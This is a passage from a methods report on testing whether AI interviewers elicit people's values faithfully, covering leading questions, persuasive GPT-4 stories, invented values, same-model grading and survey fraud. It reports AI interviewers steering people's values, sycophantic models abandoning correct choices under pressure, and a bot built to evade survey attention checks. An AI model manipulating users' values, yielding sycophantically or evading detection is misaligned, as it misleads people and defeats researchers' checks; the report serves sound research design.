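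This check could easily have missed a small shift. In the moral domain, GPT-4 questioned 91 participants, and 30 wrote a paragraph. With groups of this size, a difference on one question would have to be about 29 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even with each person's answers averaged across questions, an effect would have to be about 0.59 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The study would have had a 42% to 68% chance of detecting effects as large as those in the chatbot experiment.

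The comparison also relied only on answers given afterwards. If the questions made some people stricter about stealing bread and as many others more lenient, the shares would stay the same. The comparison group had just spent up to five minutes writing about the subject, so both groups had reflected on it. The result makes a large, uniform effect of GPT-4's questions unlikely but is compatible with the later experiment.

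A better check measures people's values before and after the interview, and takes the same measurements from a comparison group that isn't interviewed. For example, participants could rate how much they value tradition on a six-point scale.

| What participants do | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the interviewer | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Write about the subject unaided | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
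| Do an unrelated task | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Scores in the interview group rise by 0.5 points more than in the group with the unrelated task. Thinking about the subject accounts for 0.2 of this, and the interviewer for the other 0.3. After two weeks, neither effect remains. Because the first questionnaire may also prompt people to think about the subject, a random half of each group should skip it. Researchers can then check whether answering it changed the later scores.

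Averages can hide changes that cancel out, so researchers should also correlate participants' first and second scores. Suppose the correlation for tradition is 0.75 without an interview and 0.60 with one. The interview has then changed how participants rank on tradition, even if the average has not moved.

### How an interviewer influences the answers

The interview behind the "Religious Adherence" card contains several leading questions. In one, the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant feel more confident in their decisions and more aligned with their values. The participant said yes to both, in almost the same words. The answer may be sincere, but it is poor evidence because the chatbot supplied its content.

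To measure the effect, researchers can randomise the wording at that point in the interview. One group hears the leading question, another hears "What happens when you consult the Bible?", and a third hears "Does consulting the Bible ever make decisions harder?" Suppose 85% of the first group agree that it gives them confidence, 20% of the second mention confidence unprompted, and 70% of the third agree that it makes decisions harder. People may feel both, but a "yes" to either question would then be weak evidence of which feeling matters to them.

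AI interviewers have many opportunities to lead people. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either an AI system or a trained but inexperienced human. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI system asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. The extra text gives a summariser more material, but some of it may repeat the interviewer's suggestions. In the chatbot experiment, participants' written advice shared more words with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma.

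Order can affect people's choices without their noticing. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. According to *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, these interviewers can shuffle questions and answer options. Researchers can therefore vary which subject comes first. If family appears in 60% of value sets when the interview opens with family and in 35% when it opens with work, the order has influenced the result.

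An agreeable interviewer may strengthen whatever view a person states first. To test this, a study could adapt the design of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which compares a chatbot that supports users' views with one that stays impartial and gives both the same instructions on tone and format. The study could use two such interviewers and compare how far participants move from their opening position. It should first confirm that participants notice the difference between the interviewers. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations above those designed not to be, so the scale can detect a strong manipulation.

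Asking participants whether the interviewer was fair is not enough to detect whether it influenced their values. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated their AI interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality, but people can consider an interviewer impartial and still follow its lead. In the chatbot experiment, seven ratings of the chatbot, including likeability and trustworthiness, did not significantly predict whose values shifted.

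Social desirability is the wish to give answers that make a good impression. To test for it, researchers can tell a random half of participants that a person will read their interview and the other half that only software will, provided both statements are true. If the first group's value sets contain more generosity and less ambition, participants have adjusted their answers to the audience.

Demand characteristics are cues from which participants can guess which answer the researchers hope for. When the participant with the religious card objected to it, the chatbot explained the card and asked again whether it was right, which implied that accepting the card was the way to finish. Rahman and colleagues reduced such cues by telling participants that the study was about advice-giving and language models, and revealing its focus on values only at the end. Researchers can also measure how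 strongly people respond to such cues by telling one group that interviews usually make people value independence more, and another that interviews usually make them value it less. If the groups' scores differ by 0.1 points, demand is unlikely to explain a shift of 0.4. The participants need an explanation afterwards.

A second interviewer model helps to identify habits of the first. If researchers assign people to the two at random, the value sets should be similar on average, so a value that appears twice as often with one model is probably partly due to the interviewer. But models can also agree because they influence people in the same way. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people in nearly the same direction, so comparing the three would have wrongly suggested that none had any influence. A human interviewer or an unaided writing task is a stronger comparison.

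### Votes on stories written to persuade

The links in the moral graph depend on participants' votes on whether a character in a story became wiser by moving from one value to another. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write these stories and designed its instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

In one story, the narrator moves from the value "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4 first names what both values are supposedly about, in this case achievement and personal growth. It then explains what the person has understood about the first value and how each thing they used to pay attention to has changed. In the finished story, the narrator forces themselves through routines and feels exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of happy research, and the narrator realises that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable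 way to grow.

A reader who votes "yes" may believe that curiosity is wiser, or may only have understood the story. The researchers use stories because they want votes on a specific idea of wisdom, not on which value people like. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, and suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations. Real stories would be less artificial, but people also describe their own lives as progress, so real stories could sway participants in the same way.

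The shape of the graph doesn't show whether the process changed or invented values. The graph had only one small cycle (a path of links that leads back to its starting value), and the researchers take the scarcity of cycles as a sign of coherence. But if GPT-4 consistently favours curiosity over discipline, and discipline over obedience, its stories will reflect those preferences. Participants who approve every story will then produce a graph without cycles.

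A control with reversed stories would distinguish between the two explanations. For each pair of values, the same model writes two stories, one in each direction. The stories are equally long and have similar setbacks and equally happy endings. In the reversed version, the narrator follows every new interest and finishes nothing until a friend persuades them to practise the piano every morning. After a year, they can play the music they love. Each participant reads one version, chosen at random. A third group sees only the two cards and says which is wiser, or that neither is.

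| Call the move from discipline to curiosity wiser | Call the move from curiosity to discipline wiser | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | Participants judge the values and prefer curiosity. |
| 80% | 75% | Participants approve of almost any well-told change. |
| 80% | 50% | The story has some influence, but participants also prefer curiosity. |
| 40% | 40% | Participants see no gain in either direction, or find both stories unconvincing. |

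The original rule creates a link from discipline to curiosity in the first three cases, because a majority approves of that story. In the second case, it would have created the opposite link if GPT-4 had written the other story. A safer rule would create a link only if a majority approves of one direction and clearly fewer people approve of the reverse.

Applying this rule to every pair takes many votes. With three stories each, 500 participants cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 for each of the 100 links in the final graph. Distinguishing 80% approval from 50% takes about 36 votes per direction, and distinguishing 80% from 70% takes about 290. But a study of the original size could measure the stories' average influence. If half of the 1,500 votes were on reversed stories, the margin of error for the difference between the two overall approval rates would be about 4 to 5 percentage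 points.

### Values the participant never expressed

The most direct way to check whether elicitation invented a value is to trace every line of the value set to the participant's own words. For the "Religious Adherence" card, the trace might look like this.

| Line on the card | Closest statement by the participant | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where religious beliefs guide decisions | The Bible offers guidance for almost any circumstance | Supported |
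| Feelings of loyalty and blessing | Felt scared and worried during the pregnancy scare | Unsupported |
| Actions that align with religious beliefs | The girl should do what Jesus would want | Supported |
| Consequences of not adhering to the beliefs | Had not fully considered the outcome of their actions | Partly supported |
| No corresponding line | Thinks of how others would feel | Omitted |

The participant never mentioned loyalty or blessing. The chatbot probably added them because they are typical feelings for a religious person. It also left out concern for others, which the participant had said they attend to. Yet the participant objected only to using the card with people of other faiths.

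Researchers can ask the summarising model to attach a quotation to each line of its summary, but they should use software to confirm that the quotation appears in the transcript and that the participant wrote it. Two people should then judge whether the quotation supports the line. They should separately mark any idea that the interviewer introduced and the participant only accepted.

A deletion test measures how often a model adds values that are missing from the transcript. Researchers remove every mention of family from a set of transcripts and run the summariser again. If 40% of the new value sets still include family, the model is adding it based on what people generally value. Such additions are often true, so participants tend to endorse them and they may improve predictions, but they misrepresent people with unusual values.

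Research on choice blindness suggests that participants may not catch these additions. Wu extended this research to the kind of task used in RLHF. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot replies, and on some trials the next page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people reported none of their four. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

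People probably care more about their own values than about such replies, so they might notice more errors on a values card. But unnoticed errors can have lasting effects. Wu cites an experiment in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. A person who accepts an invented value and finds reasons for it can thus come to hold it.

### One model in every role

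Invented values are hardest to detect when the same model interviews people, summarises their answers, predicts their judgements and grades the results. Suppose the model associates being religious with opposing assisted dying. It adds "protecting life" to a churchgoer's value set, predicts that they will oppose a request to die, and rates the prediction as consistent with the value set. The results are consistent at every step, even though the churchgoer may support assisted dying.

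Wu's experiments with reward models show that such internal agreement can mislead. He trained reward models on preference data after swapping a share of the labels, then used each model to pick the best of up to 64 replies. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about which reply people preferred. The model's scores for the replies it picked still rose as it had more to choose from, but the scores from a reward model trained on the original labels did not improve.

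Having people answer the test cases themselves avoids this circularity, as it did in GATE. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the people with GPT-4, which played characters with invented preferences. This worked well for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgements, the subject closest to values, so a fully automated test would have been least reliable there.

Even when humans give the answers, a model may make better use of a conversation it conducted itself. Researchers can check this by having two models each use both their own conversations and the other's, as in these invented accuracy figures.

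| | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A interviews** | 74% | 68% |
| **Model B interviews** | 69% | 73% |

Accuracy averages 73.5% when one model does both jobs and 68.5% when different models do them. Five points therefore depend on using the same model for both, so a developer who gives the value sets to a different assistant should expect the lower figure.

Using a different model does not guarantee good grading either. Wu told 15 models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred a reply they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the error in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models relied on their earlier written reasons to catch the error. When those reasons were hidden, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead pressed models to abandon a choice, the median model did so 91% of the time. A grader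 should therefore not see the participant's approval, the interviewer's opinion or earlier grades, and people should grade a random sample of the same cases.

### Manipulation or welcome reflection?

Some changes to participants' values are improvements. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants finished with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. If an interview helps someone realise that they have neglected their friends, a developer has no reason to prefer that person's earlier values.

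We can't reliably tell reflection from influence by how long a change lasts. The effects of manipulation can last. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks. A real insight can also fade when people return to their habits. Delayed re-endorsement, in which participants judge their value set again after some weeks, is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

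Participants should also know how the change came about. Two weeks after the interview, researchers can show them their value sets from before and after, along with the interviewer's instructions and the questions that preceded the change. Someone who learns that the chatbot raised only the advantages of independence may want to reconsider. If they still prefer the later value set, their endorsement is stronger evidence, because they gave it knowing how the interview was conducted.

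A stricter test uses two interviewers, both accurate and equally polite, one raising considerations in favour of independence and the other in favour of loyalty. Two weeks later, participants who changed their minds are told the full procedure and asked whether they stand by the change. If 70% in each group do, they are endorsing whichever interview they happened to have, and a value set should include both considerations without ranking them. If 75% stand by a move towards independence but only 30% stand by a move towards loyalty, the case for independence has held up better on reflection, and the first interviewer is more likely to have helped people work out what they think.

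## Are the answers careful and the participants' own?

All these tests depend on participants reading the questions and answering for themselves, which researchers usually can't check. The moral graph study and the GATE experiments, like most research on value sets, recruited from online panels of people who take part in studies for money. Panels give researchers quick access to hundreds of people, but members earn more by finishing more studies. That rewards haste, second accounts, false claims of eligibility and, since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, answers written by a chatbot.

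### Haste, traded accounts and false claims

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) examined a survey of 11,114 US adults from an online marketplace. Four questions asked about things that almost nobody has done. For example, 10% of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network the researchers had made up. Overall, 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions. Bogus answers may be less common on other panels. A psychologist quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform.

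People who agree with everything distort endorsement rates in particular. In the invented foil test, 89% of participants endorsed their own value set and 75% endorsed a stranger's. If a tenth of those participants were replaced by people who say yes to every text, the figures would be about 90% and 77.5%. The endorsement rate would look slightly better, but the gap between the two figures, which is more informative, would shrink from 14 points to 12.6.

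People produce many of the bad answers that researchers often blame on bots. The same article describes a study of Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. When participants with a record of poor data named pictured objects, 96% used Indian English words, such as "brinjal" for eggplant, which suggests that they were in India. The researchers also found Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale. Someone with a second account can enter a study twice, and the researchers will count that person as two independent participants.

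False claims distort results most in studies of small groups. According to the Pew Research Center, bogus respondents are especially likely to claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers seek out both groups. Suppose a study recruits members of a religious community that makes up 1% of a panel, and 2% of the other panel members would falsely claim to belong. Of every 1,000 people screened, 10 would be members and about 20 would falsely claim to be, so about two thirds of the answers attributed to the community would come from outsiders. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking about religion in an earlier survey, among many other questions, before participants know that the answer leads to paid work.

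### How many participants use a chatbot?

The first measurements of language model use by crowd workers found high rates. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise scientific abstracts. A follow-up on Prolific in July 2023, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), put the share at about a third. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so these figures are weak evidence about other tasks.

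Two years later, Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that software could complete whole surveys. His program gave a language model an invented age, income and education, kept a record of the model's earlier answers, and imitated mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

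This shows what is possible, but not how often it happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey is much easier than joining a panel, building up an account history and avoiding detection by the panel's own monitoring. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents on seven survey platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on known AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that best separated the two. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of the five, compared with 41% on MTurk and 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some failures may come from people who pasted text or looked things up, so these figures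 are not simply counts of AI agents. A study funded by Prolific, reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged about 16% of responses on MTurk and under 1% across 12 other suppliers. Westwood points out that outsiders can't check Prolific's detector.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on people who consult a chatbot. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to records of their 712,930 submissions (completed surveys or tasks). About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT's output in at least one study, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those. The researchers couldn't see histories from other chatbots, which about three quarters of the workers also used. But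 all 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they may have relied on it more than other panel members do.

The estimates of one third and 1% are compatible, because the first comes from a single task that suits a chatbot and the second is an average over more than 127,000 studies. The rate for a written value interview is probably between them. Sehgal and colleagues found more assistance in longer and better-paid submissions, and in 55% of the assisted submissions, participants used ChatGPT for something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or a preference.

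### Why value interviews are exposed

AI-generated answers are hard to spot in a value interview because they look like good answers. When the Pew Research Center's coders sorted replies to a question about respondents' own lives, they at first counted AI-written replies as relevant. Many were fluent paragraphs about balancing a moderate income against the rising cost of healthcare and childcare. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) found stories that moved from background through a struggle to an uplifting reflection. Value interview questions about an episode in someone's life are meant to elicit similar stories.

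AI-written survey answers also tend to be pleasant and alike. Zulkey (2024), describing research on them, calls them "suspiciously nice". In the 2023 Prolific experiment, summaries that a classifier attributed to a language model scored 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27% for the other summaries.

Answers written by a chatbot can make participants appear to agree more than they do. Suppose 20 of 100 participants paste the interviewer's questions into a chatbot and submit its answers, and all 20 receive a card about compassion. If 30% of the other 80 also receive such a card, compassion will appear in 44% of value sets instead of 30%.

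Reliability can rise for the same reason. Suppose the second interview produces the same card for 60% of people who answer for themselves and 90% of those who use a chatbot. If a fifth of participants use a chatbot, the overall rate rises from 60% to 66%. Researchers could detect this by checking whether people's second cards are closer to their own first cards than to other people's, because the chatbot users' cards would all resemble one another. High internal consistency doesn't show that people answered for themselves either. Westwood's program had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.99 on a scale of how much people enjoy thinking, but only 0.70 and 0.49 on two others.

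Held-out prediction is also vulnerable if participants use a chatbot to answer both the interview questions and the test cases. The predictor is then predicting another language model's answers, which may be easier than predicting a person's.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The choice of panel may matter more than any single check, given the gap in answer quality between Prolific and MTurk. Even on a good panel, each check catches only some problems.

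**Attention checks** help screen out careless people. In Mercer's survey, 7% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions that were mostly about uncommon things, but only 1% of those who passed the trap questions did. The checks are poor at detecting AI agents, and hard ones also remove many real people. Several of the tests that Zhang and colleagues tried were useless because more than 16% of the people tested in person failed them. In *Atheists and Agnostics Are More Reflective than Religious Believers*, failures rose from 9 of 158 participants in one study to 127 of 406 in the next, after the researchers added a screen that made the check harder. Excluding almost a third of a sample could easily change which values it contains.

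**Comprehension checks** show whether people have understood the task, for instance that they should judge how a chatbot should reply rather than what the girl in the abortion question should do. They don't show whether the answers are the participants' own, because language models answer the checks at least as well as people. If the wording is difficult, the checks will mostly exclude people with little education or a different first language. Researchers should let participants who fail reread the instructions and try again.

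**Timing and typing records** can reveal pasted text or an implausibly even typing speed. Typing was the best single test in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It flagged none of the in-person participants and all the commercial agents that worked alone, but only 63% of the surveys that one agent completed with a person's help. It never detected an agent whose designer knew all the tests, although that agent cost far more to run than the survey paid. Pasting doesn't prove AI use, since people also draft answers elsewhere. Typing records can't help with ratings and multiple-choice answers, which featured in about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found. Recording keystrokes also requires consent, especially when people write about their faith or health, because the records can include text they deleted.

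Blocking copy and paste slows cheating, but it also removes the best evidence of it. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, blocked it in a survey about drones and privacy and found that this lowered the quality of the MTurk data.

**Live or spoken interviews** are the hardest to fake. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, consider supervised video sessions the strongest verification, but warn that they require extra staff and reduce privacy. For 200 participants, 15-minute interviews take 50 hours, not counting missed appointments. To save time, researchers could interview a random fifth of participants live and compare their value sets with those of the rest. If the typed interviews produce much more uniform values, researchers should look for generated text, although people may also say different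 things to a person than they would type.

**Identity checks** make it harder to hold several accounts, but a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's answer. The checks also put off honest people. Mercer asked respondents for their name and address to match them to voter records. Only 49% agreed, and 36% of the sample could be matched. Those who refused were more careful than those who agreed: 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Keeping only the matched respondents therefore made the problem of careless answers worse.

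**Asking people openly** to write their own answers takes almost no effort, but the wording matters. In the 2023 experiment, asking people to summarise "in your own words" had no significant effect. A direct request not to use language models, combined with showing the text as an image, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. With the direct request, however, the summaries people wrote themselves retained fewer of the essential keywords.

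Asking participants afterwards whether they used a model is less reliable. Only 11 of the 31 workers who had almost certainly used one in that experiment admitted it. Even in a survey of researchers about crowdsourcing, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), nine of 155 respondents reported using generative AI to fill it in. People will be more candid if researchers promise to pay them regardless of their answer. The question should also distinguish using a model for translation or spelling from using it for content, since someone who uses a chatbot to correct their English may still be describing their own values.

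### When exclusions create a difference

Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but excluding people afterwards can make them different again. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to a long interview and 100 to a short questionnaire, then ask participants whether they endorse the resulting value set. Each group contains 60 patient people, of whom 90% endorse it, and 40 impatient people, of whom 40% do, so the two methods are equally good. An attention check comes at the end, when the interview has tired out more of the impatient people than the questionnaire has. If more of them therefore fail the check, excluding those who fail would leave a larger share of patient people in the interview group and make the interview look better.

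| | Interview | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse, out of everyone assigned | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Impatient people who fail the check | 30 | 10 |
| Endorse, out of those who pass | 58 of 70 (83%) | 66 of 90 (73%) |

The exclusions have given the interview a false ten-point advantage. A larger study would only make that result more convincing. Researchers can prevent this by running the check before assignment, when neither method can have affected it, and then analysing everyone assigned.

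Excluding people based on typing records causes a similar problem when only one method involves writing. Researchers who exclude everyone who pasted text will remove chatbot users from the interview group but leave them in the questionnaire group. Screening everyone with the same writing task before assignment would treat both groups equally. Researchers should also never exclude people for endorsing a foil or a reversed card. These people may look inattentive, but their answers are what the study is meant to measure, and removing them guarantees that the method will seem to work.

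The plan should therefore specify the checks, how many failures lead to exclusion, any time limits, the treatment of duplicate accounts and unfinished sessions, and the version and threshold of any AI detector. Someone who doesn't know the participant's group or results should decide doubtful cases. If the rules prove too lenient, researchers can report a stricter analysis beside the planned one. *What do participants think of our research practices?* did this after 32.8% of its MTurk participants expressed positive or neutral views of scientific fraud, compared with 9.3% of those from a university subject pool.

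### Can simulated participants replace people?

One possible response to careless answers and chatbot use is to simulate participants instead of recruiting them. Researchers usually do this by giving a language model a profile of a person and having it answer as that person would.

When Li and colleagues had models play characters for GATE in 2023, the method worked for questions about articles and email addresses but not about the ethics of stealing bread. A short profile of someone's hobbies and career suggests which articles they will read but reveals little about when they would excuse a theft. Newer models may play such characters better, but they still have to guess whatever the profile leaves out.

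Kennedy, a Pew researcher, describes the same weakness in *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), saying that simulated polls can stereotype demographic groups and understate disagreement. Westwood's program shows how this can happen even when each answer is plausible. Among the people it invented, 94.3% of those over 65 owned their home, but none of those under 30 did. Westwood wanted believable individuals rather than an accurate population, so this doesn't count against his study. But a similar simulation of values might include no young Christians who support abortion rights, and a value-elicitation method is most useful for people who don't fit their group's pattern. Simulations based on long interviews, like those of Park and colleagues, capture more of the individual, but they require interviewing each person first.

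Simulated participants are still useful in a pilot, where they can show that an interviewer repeats itself or never reaches a card. They are even more useful for debugging, because researchers can decide in advance what the method should find. For example, researchers can instruct a simulated participant to value encouraging faith "but only with fellow Christians" and check whether that restriction appears on the card. If it doesn't, the method has a fault. A method that passes this test may still fail with real people, who are vaguer and sometimes contradict themselves.

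Researchers can also use simulations to test the code for a power analysis, but they should estimate variation from human data. Suppose one method scores 0.3 points higher than another, and human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 while simulated ones have a standard deviation of 0.5. The effect would look twice as large in the simulation (*d* = 0.6 instead of 0.3), and researchers would recruit about 45 people per group when they need about 175.

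Simulated participants can't validate a value set. Suppose a method gives a churchgoer a card about protecting life, and a language model imitating that churchgoer endorses it. The endorsement is evidence about the churchgoer only if the imitation is accurate. That assumes a model can represent this person's values, which is what the study is supposed to test. Checking the imitation requires the churchgoer's own answers, which could have tested the card directly.

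A more defensible proposal is to use simulations to supplement human answers. Researchers simulate answers for a large sample of people, collect real answers from a random part of it, and use the difference between the real and simulated answers to correct the simulated average. If the two correlate at 0.5, answers from 200 people and a very large number of simulated ones give an average about as precise as answers from 267 people alone. But the correction applies only to the population and questions for which researchers have human answers, and it can't show whether a particular person's value set is right.
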